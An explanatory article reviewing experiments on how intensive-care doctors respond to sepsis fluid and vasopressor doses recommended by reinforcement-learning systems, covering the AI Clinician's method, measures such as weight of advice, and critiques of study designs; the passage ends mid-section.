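# How clinicians respond to treatment recommendations from reinforcement learning

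## What are doctors shown when a reinforcement-learning system recommends a dose?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which action to take in each situation to maximise a total reward over time. Researchers have applied it to hospital records to derive rules for treating patients, most often those with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Such a system uses a patient's latest measurements to display a recommended drug dose, and the doctor then decides what to give.

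Since 2023, two research groups, one at Imperial College London and one centred on Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, have run experiments in which they showed intensive-care staff recommended doses and recorded what the staff did next. A dose is an odd kind of advice to test because nobody knows the right one.

### Sepsis and its two main drugs

The World Health Organization defines sepsis as an immune response to infection so extreme that it damages the body's own tissues and organs. The review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (2026) cites a global estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths that year.

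Much of the immediate danger comes from low blood pressure, which McMullan and Silversides (2026), in *Fluids in sepsis*, trace to several faults. The vessel walls produce too much nitric oxide, which relaxes them, so blood pools in the veins and less of it returns to the heart. The walls also leak fluid from the blood into the surrounding tissue. In some patients the heart muscle weakens too. As a result, the organs get too little oxygen.

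Besides antibiotics, doctors treat this mainly with intravenous fluid and vasopressors. The fluid, usually a salt solution, refills the veins so that more blood reaches the heart and each beat pumps more. Vasopressors are drugs, such as noradrenaline (called norepinephrine in the US), that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. With too little of either treatment, the organs don't get enough blood.

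Too much fluid also does harm. The surplus leaks into the tissues, where it lengthens the distance oxygen has to travel and squeezes the smallest vessels. It also raises the pressure in the veins that drain the kidneys, so the patient passes less urine, which a doctor may mistake for a lack of fluid and respond to by giving more. The benefit of giving fluid often fades within an hour. McMullan and Silversides describe a trial by Andrews and colleagues in adults with septic shock (roughly, sepsis in which blood pressure stays too low without vasopressors). Patients on an aggressive protocol received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid in six hours and 48.1% of them died, compared with 2 litres and 33% for patients on usual care. The protocol also included vasopressors and transfusions, so fluid may not explain the whole difference in deaths.

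Noradrenaline tightens blood vessels throughout the body, including those that feed the gut, and *A potential role for trace amines in the treatment of septic shock* (2025) links this to damage in the abdominal organs. High doses are associated with irregular heart rhythms and blocked blood supply to tissues, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026). Patients on very high doses also die more often, but according to the review, the dose may only reflect how ill they already were.

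A doctor has to balance fluid and vasopressors, which partly substitute for each other. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guideline (2026) suggests at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about 2.1 litres for a 70 kg adult, and rates the evidence for this as low. It recommends noradrenaline as the first vasopressor and an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. The guideline doesn't specify an amount of fluid beyond the first 30 ml per kilogram. If the organs still lack blood, it suggests either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital.

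Doctors differ in how much fluid they give and when they start vasopressors, which the trial protocol *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* (2025) attributes to a lack of robust data on both questions. In one survey of intensive care that McMullan and Silversides cite, half of the patients who had not responded to a first dose of fluid received more.

### How the AI Clinician learned a dosing rule

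*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the best-known attempt to fill this gap with a computer. Its system, the AI Clinician, used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of past records without trying new actions. A chess program can learn by trying bad moves, but nobody will let a program try bad doses on patients, so the AI Clinician learned from records of what doctors in Boston had already done.

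The records covered 17,083 adults with sepsis in the intensive care units of a teaching hospital. The researchers divided each patient's records from up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis into four-hour blocks. Each block held 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, blood results, and the fluid and drugs already given.

A clustering algorithm then grouped blocks with similar values into 750 patient states. A patient moves between these states as the hours pass and ends in one of two extra states, discharge or death.

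The researchers divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions per block. The lowest level is no dose, and the other four are quarters of the range of doses that doctors had used.

The reward comes only at the end: plus 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days, minus 100 if not. A better blood pressure along the way earns nothing. In a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, defend this choice by pointing to trials in which treatments improved the short-term numbers and worsened survival. (They also call the system a proof of concept, nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.)

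Once the states, actions and rewards were defined, the program counted how often patients moved from each state to each of the others after each action. It dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so it can only recommend treatments that doctors had used with some regularity in similar patients.

From those counts it computed a Q-value for every action in every state. The Q-value is the estimated future reward of giving a certain treatment now and following the policy afterwards, and a policy is a rule that says which treatment to give in each patient state. In symbols:

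$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

Here $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability, estimated from counts, that a patient given treatment $a$ in state $s$ moves to state $s'$. $R(s')$ is the reward on arrival, which is zero unless the stay has ended, and $\pi(s')$ is the policy's treatment for the new state. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less. At 0.99 it has little effect, because a reward loses only about an eighth of its weight over the 14 or so blocks of an average patient record.

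Q-values depend on the policy, and the policy should depend on the Q-values, so the program updates them in turn. It starts with a random policy and calculates the Q-values under it. It then forms a new policy by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state, and recalculates the Q-values. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, then recommends the top-ranked action in each state.

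All of this assumes that a patient's present state contains everything that matters about their past, so two patients in the same state get the same recommendation even if they reached it in different ways.

### One patient, from chart to advice

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman weighing 70 kg is spending her first morning in intensive care with pneumonia. Between eight and noon, her mean arterial pressure averages 58 mmHg and her heart rate averages 112 beats per minute. She passes 90 ml of urine in that time and receives 400 ml of fluid, along with noradrenaline at up to 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Her blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen, is 3.4 mmol per litre.

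The program puts these values and the rest of the 48 on common scales and looks for the nearest of its 750 group centres. Say that is state 412. For state 412 it holds a grid of 25 cells, each with a Q-value, apart from some blanks where doctors almost never gave that combination. Suppose the best cell, at 61, pairs 50 to 180 ml of fluid over four hours with noradrenaline between 0.22 and 0.45. The runner-up, at 58, pairs 180 to 530 ml with noradrenaline between 0.08 and 0.22. (The dose ranges are the system's own. The Q-values are made up.)

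The program converts each range in the chosen cell into a single dose, the median of what doctors gave within that range. For this woman, the recommendation might be 100 ml of fluid over four hours, or 25 ml an hour, and noradrenaline at 0.30. That is a quarter of the fluid and three times the noradrenaline she was getting in the morning. On average, too, the AI Clinician recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. At four o'clock the program repeats the procedure with new measurements.

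Survival scores plus 100 and death minus 100, so if one ignores the discount, a score of 61 corresponds to a predicted survival of about 80%, and a score of 58 to about 79%. The two treatments are quite different, but their scores are nearly equal. Near-ties like this are common. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) noticed them in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, when they built a display around a retrained copy of the system. A doctor who reads only the recommended doses cannot see a near-tie. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the basic advice was a line of text giving two doses, with no range or level of confidence.

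Whether the policy is any good is a separate matter, and the records cannot answer it directly, because the doctors in them were following their own judgement. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a policy would do from records of patients whom doctors treated differently. The version that Komorowski and colleagues used, weighted importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight:

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

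For each block $t$, the fraction divides the probability that the policy would choose the treatment the patient got by the probability that doctors would choose it. If the policy always took its top action, a single mismatch would make the whole product zero, so the researchers let it take that action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the others. If doctors in some state choose the advised treatment one time in five, a patient who got it has her weight multiplied by about five, while a patient who got a different, equally common treatment has his multiplied by about 0.002. After a few blocks, nearly all the weight is on patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done. The weighted average of the patients' outcomes estimates what would happen if doctors always followed the policy.

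Komorowski and colleagues applied this method to records of 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals. They scored the learned policy at 84.5 and the doctors' actual treatment at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. Jeter and colleagues dispute the estimate because, in their own smaller reconstruction, the method mostly ranked giving no drugs above what doctors did. Komorowski and colleagues replied in 2019 that the no-drug score was based only on the healthiest patients.

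### Why a dose is harder to judge than a diagnosis

Most research on doctors and AI advice concerns diagnosis. For example, a program flags a possible cancer on an X-ray, the doctor agrees or disagrees, and the researchers check both against a known answer. They can then count how often the doctor was right or wrong to follow the program.

Sepsis dose recommendations can't be checked against a known correct dose, because each patient gets only one course of treatment and nobody sees what a different one would have done. Expert opinion is a weaker substitute than it is for X-rays, because experts disagree about fluids and vasopressors.

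The decisions also come in sequence, as Sivaraman and colleagues stress in their 2023 study. A litre of fluid at noon changes the blood pressure on which the four o'clock decision depends, and if the patient dies three weeks later, no one can attribute the death to either decision. Because she will decide again, the doctor can also give a small dose, check the patient in an hour, and put off judging whether the program was right.

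Doses are continuous, so a doctor can compromise between their own plan and the recommendation, which a yes-or-no diagnosis doesn't allow. For example, a doctor who meant to give 100 ml an hour and then reads a recommendation of 25 may settle on 60. A study that records only agreement or disagreement will miss this compromise.

Because the right dose was unknown, researchers assessed doctors' decisions in different ways. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) measured how far the advice moved the doses but did not judge whether the change was an improvement. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) compared each decision with the program's recommendation, the decision of the clinician who had treated the real patient, and the majority choice of senior doctors who saw no advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used under-doses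 and over-doses so extreme that they could label them unsafe without knowing the ideal dose. In the largest experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), five experienced intensive-care physicians scored every available treatment for every case before the study began, from most likely to harm the patient to most likely to help.

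### Where the advice came from

Only two of these studies showed doctors the output of a real reinforcement-learning system. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) showed doctors the AI Clinician's own doses for 24 patients from its original database. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the system on data from 18,143 patients in a newer edition of that database and showed its recommendations for four of them.

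Festor and colleagues invented the doses they showed doctors. They told participants that the doses came from a program that had done well on past data but had not yet been tested prospectively, and revealed the truth after the study. The screen included four explanations of the kind a reinforcement-learning system can produce, one of them about differences in Q-value. An experiment like this can show how doctors react to a bad dose they believe came from an AI, but not how often a real system would recommend one. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), reports where 19 of the same 38 doctors were looking. It came out before the main paper but draws on the same sessions, so it is not a separate test.

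The 2026 experiment used advice that a model had learned from records by a simpler method than reinforcement learning. A neural network finds the 100 past cases most similar to the present one. The program groups them by the treatment they received over the next four hours and recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest share of in-hospital deaths. It doesn't calculate a Q-value or look for the best follow-up treatment, so the death rates reflect whatever care those patients received later. The doctor sees much the same output as from a reinforcement-learning system, a fluid plan and a vasopressor plan that a computer drew from old cases, but the mistakes in those plans may differ.

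| Study | Year | Participants | Setting | Source of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | 2023 | 86 intensive-care doctors | Patient cases on a computer, in person or over Zoom | Reinforcement learning (the AI Clinician) |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | 2023 | 24 intensive-care clinicians, mostly senior physicians, from one US hospital system | Four patient cases over Zoom, thinking aloud | Reinforcement learning (the AI Clinician, retrained on newer records) |
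| Festor and colleagues | 2025 | 38 intensive-care doctors | Simulated ward in London, with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse | The researchers, who invented the doses |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 2024 | 19 of those 38 doctors | The same simulated ward, with eye-tracking glasses | The researchers, who invented the doses |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | 2026 | 228 US critical-care physicians | Online experiment with four to six complex cases each | Another learned model (death rates among similar past cases) |

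## How much does a recommended dose change what doctors prescribe?

Nagendran and colleagues ran a vignette study, an experiment in which doctors make decisions on written or on-screen cases. They compared intensive-care doctors who saw the AI Clinician's doses with doctors who treated the same patients without advice. The fluid doses differed by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the noradrenaline doses by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The woman with pneumonia in the earlier example was getting 100 ml of fluid an hour and 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, so changes of that size would matter to her.

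It is harder to tell whether the doctors followed the advice, because the 90 ml is an absolute difference. A group of doctors that gives more fluid after advice to give less adds as much to it as a group that complies. Other measures of a doctor's response also miss things.

### Agreement without influence

The simplest measure is concordance, the share of decisions that match the recommendation. Researchers can compute it from ordinary hospital records, but a high value doesn't show that the recommendations influenced doctors. Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) tested a model that learned from similar past cases, not by reinforcement learning, on 6,928 patients whose records were not in its training data. Its advice matched what the patients' doctors had done in 67.6% of fluid decisions and 90.5% of vasopressor decisions, though none of those doctors had seen the advice. Much of the agreement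 was probably on easy decisions, such as giving no vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was fine.

Concordance therefore means little unless we know how often doctors would have agreed with the model anyway. The 2026 experiment measured this by having each of its 228 physicians treat one randomly chosen case without advice. In the group shown a single recommended treatment, 26.8% of decisions made with advice matched the model's plan, compared with 8.0% of those made without it. If every physician who would have chosen the plan anyway still chose it, the advice switched about a fifth of the remaining decisions to the model's plan (18.8 of 92 percentage points).

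The 26.8% concordance is far below 90.5%, but it comes from deliberately hard cases with 14 to 16 possible treatments each, and physicians rarely chose the model's plan on their own. Only the 26.8% figure reflects any influence of the model on physicians.

### Dose shift and weight of advice

Because doses are numbers, researchers can also measure how far a recommendation moves them. Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, measured the "response shift", which is the difference between a person's answers before and after seeing an AI's answer. The study came from the same laboratory as the 86-doctor study, but its participants were 167 online workers who predicted Portuguese pupils' school grades, a task with known right answers. People shifted more when they worked with the more accurate of two AIs, and their errors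 shrank. But in one comparison, the group that shifted more also ended up further from the correct answers.

How much a doctor changes a dose, in raw units, also depends on how far the recommended dose is from the one the doctor had in mind. A doctor who would have given 0.10 and sees a recommendation of 0.12 can move by only 0.02 before reaching it. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, had 27 students estimate the distances between European capitals, then showed them advice that differed from their estimates by 5% to 75%. The students changed their estimates more when the advice was further away.

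The weight of advice deals with this by dividing the movement by the distance to the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{first dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{first dose}}$$

Suppose the woman's doctor would have kept her noradrenaline at 0.10, reads a recommendation of 0.30, and sets the pump to 0.15. The weight of advice is 0.05 divided by 0.20, or 0.25, because the doctor moved a quarter of the way to the recommended dose. In the earlier example, the doctor planned 100 ml of fluid an hour, read a recommendation of 25, and chose 60, so the weight is 40 divided by 75, or 0.53.

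For comparison, in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students guessed the dates of historical events and gave another student's guess a mean weight of 0.27. Students who knew more gave it less weight (0.20) than students who knew less (0.33). Doctors may be more receptive, at least to a well-established algorithm. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), British general practitioners estimated patients' risk of bowel cancer before and after seeing the result of a validated risk calculator. On average, they gave the calculator and their own judgement about equal weight.

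The formula can't be used when the advised dose equals the doctor's first dose, because the denominator is zero. A doctor who plans to give 0.10, is advised to give 0.10 and gives 0.10 may have followed the advice or never looked at it. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, excluded 2.33% of answers for this reason. The share could be much higher in sepsis, where the doctor and the program may both choose no vasopressor.

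A related problem occurs when the recommended dose is very close to the dose the doctor first planned. If the doctor plans 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.11 and gives 0.13, the weight is 3, although the dose has barely changed.

The weight can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when the advice is far from the doctor's planned dose. A doctor who plans 0.10, reads 0.30 and gives 0.35 has a weight of 1.25, and one who gives 0.05 has a weight of −0.25. Schultze and colleagues follow the common convention of setting weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, as does *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Under that convention, a doctor who halves the noradrenaline after advice to triple it gets a weight of 0, the same as one who doesn't change the dose. Some versions of the formula use absolute values, which is worse, because this doctor then gets +0.25,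 the same as one who moved a quarter of the way towards the advice.

Advice can have an effect even when its weight is zero. When the advice was closest to their own estimates, the students in the capitals experiment kept those estimates about 80% of the time, but became more confident in them. A recommended dose that confirms a doctor's plan could also make the doctor more confident in it, and might stop the doctor from looking for a reason to change it.

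Averages can also mislead. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed data from earlier advice experiments and found three clusters of weights in each. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from ten doctors who all meet the program halfway, or from five who ignore it and five who copy it. Those two groups would pose very different risks if the program recommended a badly wrong dose.

To calculate a weight of advice, researchers need each doctor to choose a dose before seeing the recommendation. Asking for that dose may change the result, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just committed to. Nagendran and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for only one dose per patient and comparing doctors who saw advice with doctors who didn't. However, this design can't show how much the advice changed any individual doctor's dose.

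### Measures of good influence, and a case against measuring reliance

None of these measures shows whether a change was helpful or harmful. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposed metrics meant to show this and applied them to four experiments on diagnosis with more than 300 clinicians. Each experiment recorded clinicians' decisions before and after the AI's advice.

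Their Influence Index is the clinicians' agreement with the AI after seeing its advice minus their agreement beforehand, both corrected for chance. It exposes the weakness of plain concordance very clearly. Radiologists reading knee scans ended up agreeing with the AI in 71% of cases, and orthopaedic doctors reading spinal X-rays in 72%. But the radiologists had switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of cases, and the orthopaedic doctors in 19%. The Influence Index was 0.00 for the knee scans and 0.27 for the X-rays. (There were only seven orthopaedic doctors, and the index for the knee scans was slightly above zero in every subgroup, so the exact values deserve some caution.)

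A second metric, appropriate influence, measures whether clinicians responded well to the advice more often than chance would produce:

$$\text{appropriate influence}=1-\frac{1-R}{1-E(R)}$$

$R$ is the share of cases with an appropriate response, such as switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, or keeping a right answer when the AI is wrong. $E(R)$ is the share expected if the clinician's decisions and the AI's were unrelated. For the knee scans, $R$ was 0.28 and the score was −0.59, which implies that $E(R)$ was about 0.55. The score for all four experiments together was −0.05.

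Those numbers are probably too low. When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident. A radiologist who was already correct and certain can't move any higher on the confidence scale, so the case lowers the score.

In sepsis, researchers could compute the Influence Index for dose levels, because it requires two decisions but no right answer. They could not compute appropriate influence, because it requires a known right answer for every case and no dose of fluid is known to be the right one.

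Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers have fallen into a "trap" by judging clinical AI on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance, the four words behind their acronym. They complain that many studies ignore partial use of a recommendation, and that experiments give the AI an unrealistic role. In a study the advice arrives just before the decision, whereas on a ward it might appear after the doctor has entered the order, when it is useless. They also point out that the AI's task is usually only part of what the clinician is trying to do, so even wrong advice may prompt a test that helps the patient. They add that clinicians find unplanned uses for AI, such as using its explanation to justify a decision to a colleague.

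Weight of advice addresses the complaint about partial use, but not the others. If the woman's doctor reads the recommended 0.30, finds it odd, and orders an ultrasound of the heart but leaves the noradrenaline at 0.10, the weight of advice is zero, even though the ultrasound may be the most useful thing done that morning.

Still, a hospital needs to know how closely its doctors follow recommended doses, because a doctor who follows a bad recommendation gives the patient a bad dose. Sivaraman and colleagues (2025) also want researchers to keep measuring this, but in more realistic experiments, and to look at the clinician's wider goals as well.

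### The 86-doctor experiment

Nagendran and colleagues recruited 86 doctors (31 senior, 42 intermediate and 13 junior) with a median of 11 years' experience. Each doctor treated 16 patients on a screen that resembled a British hospital's electronic record, choosing a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose for the next hour. The first four patients were the same for everyone and served as practice, so only the other 12 counted towards the results.

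Those 12 came from the study's pool of 24 real patients. The researchers chose half of the pool by hand. For three of these patients, the AI's doses of both drugs were close to what the real doctors had given. For three more only the vasopressor dose was close, for another three only the fluid dose, and for the last three neither. The researchers filled the other half by sorting all the patients in the AI Clinician's training records into 12 clusters and taking a typical patient from each. These patients were less ill than the ones chosen by hand.

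Every doctor worked under four conditions, or arms, with different patients in each:

- no advice, only the patient's data;
- peers' doses, a plot of what doctors in the records had given to patients in the same one of the AI Clinician's 750 states;
- the AI's dose, as a line of text;
- the AI's dose with a short explanation.

The researchers showed each patient to half of the doctors in one arm and half in another, so they could compare doses for the same patient with and without advice. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every arm, with or without advice.

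The table gives the average absolute shift from the no-advice arm, with standard deviations in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the advice had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| What doctors saw | Fluid shift (ml/h) | p-value | Vasopressor shift (mcg/kg/min) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
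| Peers' doses | 70 (86) | 0.872 | 0.04 (0.06) | 0.201 |
| AI dose | 90 (83) | 0.002 | 0.05 (0.09) | 0.010 |

The shifts were almost the same when the AI's dose came with an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that AI advice strongly influenced prescriptions but that peers' doses had no significant influence.

These averages depend partly on which patients the researchers picked. In half of the cases, the AI's fluid dose was close to usual practice, so following it would have required little change from doctors. A different mix of patients would have produced a different average, so one can't assume that the figure of 90 ml an hour would hold on a ward.

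### Did the doctors move towards the advice?

The absolute shift in dose doesn't show whether doctors moved toward the AI's recommendation or away from it. Suppose doctors without advice give a patient 100 ml an hour on average, and the AI recommends 25. The absolute shift is 60 ml an hour whether the doctors who see the advice average 40 or 160.

The average absolute shift will also be above zero even if the advice has no effect. If two groups of ten doctors treat the same patient without any advice, and doses vary between doctors with a standard deviation of 150 ml an hour (a made-up figure), the two group averages will typically differ by about 50 ml an hour by chance. Some part of the 70 and the 90 must be noise of this kind, but we can't tell how much from the averages.

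The reported p-values can't come from testing whether the average absolute shift in dose exceeds zero. An average of 70 with a standard deviation of 86 across 24 patients is four standard errors above zero, which would give a p-value below 0.001, but the reported value is 0.872. The tests most likely compared the doses themselves, where increases for some patients cancel decreases for others. If so, the AI's advice moved doses in a consistent direction overall and the peers' doses did not. That would be good evidence that the AI's advice had a real influence, although it wouldn't show that doses moved toward the AI's recommendation.

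A simple, direct test would be to measure how far each prescribed dose is from the AI's dose and check whether the gap is smaller among doctors who had seen the AI's dose. Nagendran and colleagues calculated this gap but used it to compare doctors with different attitudes and experience. Their data are public, so someone else could compare this gap between the study arms.

The 2026 experiment gives clearer evidence than the 2023 study that doctors move towards the advice, since the share choosing the model's exact plan rose from 8.0% to 26.8%. However, that model was not trained by reinforcement learning. Doctors in the 2023 study probably also moved towards the AI's doses, because advice seems unlikely to push them consistently the other way, but the published averages don't establish this.

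The evidence that AI advice influences doctors more than peers' doses do is weaker still. Both p-values for the AI are below 0.05 and both for peers are above it, but they compare each kind of advice with no advice, not with the other. The AI also gave one dose per drug, while the peers' arm showed a whole distribution, which a doctor could take as permission to prescribe almost any dose within it. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the peers' doses also differed in size from the AI's, and advice further from a doctor's own choice tends to produce larger shifts.

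*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* provides some support for the claim. Clinicians estimated how likely patients with advanced cancer were to die soon, and gave a weight of 0.44 to advice from an algorithm and 0.31 to advice from another clinician. But they were making forecasts, which could later be checked against what happened.

Nagendran and colleagues also made no correction for multiple comparisons, although they ran six tests on the shifts, counting the explanation arm. With a threshold of 0.05, one test in twenty will be significant by chance when there is no real effect, so when a study runs many tests, each needs a stricter threshold. The strictest common correction divides 0.05 by six and requires a p-value below about 0.008. The AI's effect on fluid meets that threshold (p = 0.002), but its effect on vasopressors narrowly misses it (p = 0.010).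 Both effects are significant under Holm's method, a less strict correction that relaxes the threshold step by step.

The fluid result therefore looks solid and the vasopressor result less so. An earlier report of the experiment supports this reading. *Impact of XAI dose suggestions on the prescriptions of ICU doctors* (Nagendran, Gordon and Faisal, 2022) described 85 doctors and 16 patients, and found that AI advice had a significant effect on fluid doses but not on vasopressor doses.

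### Why advice can make doctors differ more

In the 2023 study, a shared recommendation brought doctors' doses closer together only when the recommended dose was lower than what doctors gave without advice. When it was higher, doses varied more from doctor to doctor. This happened with peers' doses as well as with the AI's.

A little algebra offers a possible reason. Let $w$ be each doctor's weight of advice, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of doses without advice, and $D$ the gap between the advised dose and the average unaided dose. If a doctor's weight has nothing to do with the dose they would have given anyway, the variance of the final doses is

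$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{final})=E\big[(1-w)^2\big]\,\sigma^2+\operatorname{Var}(w)\,D^2$$

The first term shrinks as doctors give the advice more weight, because they all move towards the recommended dose. The second term grows when some doctors follow the advice and others don't, and it grows with the square of the gap.

Suppose unaided doctors prescribe an average of 100 ml an hour, with a standard deviation of 60, and that half of them ignore any advice and half copy it. Advice to give 25 lowers the standard deviation to 57, while advice to give 300 raises it to 109, even though the doctors respond to advice in the same way. The results differ because 300 is much further from the average than 25 is. Low advice can never be more than 100 below the average, since a dose can't be negative, but high advice can be much further above it.

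Doctors may also disagree more about increasing a treatment than about reducing it, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Either way, because the AI Clinician tends to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than usual, it might make fluid doses on a ward more uniform but vasopressor doses more varied, which could disappoint a hospital that hoped to make care more uniform.

### Attitude, experience and willingness to use the system

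Before the experiment, the doctors answered four questions about their attitude to AI, which the researchers combined into one score. Doctors who were more positive about AI prescribed doses only slightly closer to the AI's. The correlation between a doctor's score and the gap between their dose and the AI's was −0.078 for fluid (p = 0.075) and −0.074 for vasopressors (p = 0.092).

Years of experience made no difference for fluid (p = 0.862). For vasopressors the correlation was −0.086 (p = 0.047), meaning more experienced doctors were slightly closer to the AI's dose. Nagendran and colleagues describe this as no significant association, although the p-value is below the 0.05 threshold they seem to apply elsewhere.

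That is inconsistent, but their conclusion is probably right. A correlation of −0.086 explains less than 1% of the variation. A correlation that small also needs about 500 data points to reach p = 0.047, and there were only 86 doctors, so the test must have treated each decision as if it came from a different doctor. A doctor's experience is the same for all of their decisions, and a test that took this into account would probably give a larger p-value.

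A more serious weakness is that distance from the AI's dose measures how closely a doctor agreed with the AI, not how much the advice changed the prescription. A doctor who would have prescribed close to the AI's dose anyway counts as a close follower, while one who moved a long way towards it from a distant starting point may count as a sceptic. The weak correlations show that enthusiasts and veterans didn't end up much closer to the AI's dose than other doctors, but the advice may still have moved some doctors more than others.

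Afterwards, the doctors rated how likely they would be to use such a system for sepsis, on a scale from 1 to 5. Doctors still in training averaged 2.55 and senior doctors 2.16, both below the midpoint of 3. Ratings were slightly higher for the usefulness of a display that showed peers' doses and the AI's together, averaging 2.98 among trainees and 2.39 among senior doctors. The doctors had therefore prescribed measurably different doses after seeing advice from a system they said they would probably not use. A hospital that surveyed its staff before installing such a system could underestimate how much it would affect their prescribing.

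## Do doctors accept a recommendation whole, in part or not at all?

A prescription alone doesn't show whether a doctor used a recommendation. A doctor who gives 60 ml of fluid an hour after reading a recommendation of 25 may have compromised between it and the dose they had in mind, or may have dismissed it and chosen 60 for some other reason. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) therefore asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients, three of them with advice from the retrained AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system. Half of the clinicians accepted some parts of the advice and refused others, and seven ignored it throughout.

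### Four patients and a short list of choices

Fifteen of the clinicians were attending physicians, the most senior doctors in an American intensive care unit. Three were fellows, doctors in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, who are not physicians but also decide on sepsis treatment.

The researchers searched the records for moments when the system's advice differed from what doctors had most often done for patients in the same state. These cases show whether advice can change a clinician's mind, but clinicians probably agree with the system less often in them than they would on an ordinary day on a ward.

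| Patient | AI Clinician's advice | Majority of attendings without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 76, on a ventilator, low blood pressure | Fluid unchanged, vasopressor up | Fluid up, vasopressor unchanged |
| Woman, 39, diabetes and poor kidney function | Fluid up, vasopressor up | Fluid up, vasopressor unchanged |
| Man, 74, heart failure, on a high vasopressor dose | Fluid up, vasopressor down | Fluid up, vasopressor down |
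| Woman, 63, low blood pressure after earlier treatment | Fluid up, vasopressor unchanged | Fluid up, vasopressor unchanged |

Each clinician treated the first patient without advice and the other three with it. The advice appeared first as a line of text and then with one of two explanatory charts. Clinicians tended to find the charts more useful than text alone, but the charts did not visibly change their choices. The order of the patients was random, but everyone saw the displays in the same order.

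The system recommended exact doses, but the clinicians could only say whether they would start or raise each treatment, stop or lower it, or leave it unchanged. This made the answers easy to compare but lost a good deal of information about dose and timing. If the system recommends 75 ml of fluid and the clinician wants to give a litre, both count as "raise". A clinician who agrees with giving a vasopressor but would wait two hours before starting it counts as disagreeing.

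### How often the choices matched

Clinicians matched the system on both treatments in 30 of 72 decisions (about 42%) with advice and in 8 of 24 (33%) without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and two more matches among the unaided decisions would have eliminated it.

Agreement with the majority of attendings fell from 63% without advice to 50% with it, but the comparison favors the unaided group. The researchers determined the majority from the attendings' unaided decisions, which made up 15 of the 24 decisions in that group. Most of the group therefore helped set the standard they were compared with. The advice might have drawn clinicians away from the usual treatment, but this overlap would raise the unaided group's agreement even if the advice had no effect.

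If the advice did lead clinicians away from the majority's choice, it seldom led them to adopt the system's full recommendation. Clinicians departed from the majority in 36 of the 72 decisions they made with advice, and they matched the system on both treatments in only six of those 36.

The other 24 full matches must all come from the man of 74 and the woman of 63, because only for them did the system and the majority agree. Those matches therefore don't show whether clinicians followed the advice or habit. The system and the majority disagreed on the women of 76 and 39, so decisions about them are more informative. If each patient came up about equally often with advice, clinicians made about 36 aided decisions on these two women. They followed the system in six, the majority in 12, and neither in about 18. A clinician could follow neither by, for example, raising both treatments for the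 woman of 76.

### Four ways of responding

The transcripts help explain those in-between decisions. The researchers coded what each of the 24 clinicians said about the advice and sorted them into four groups.

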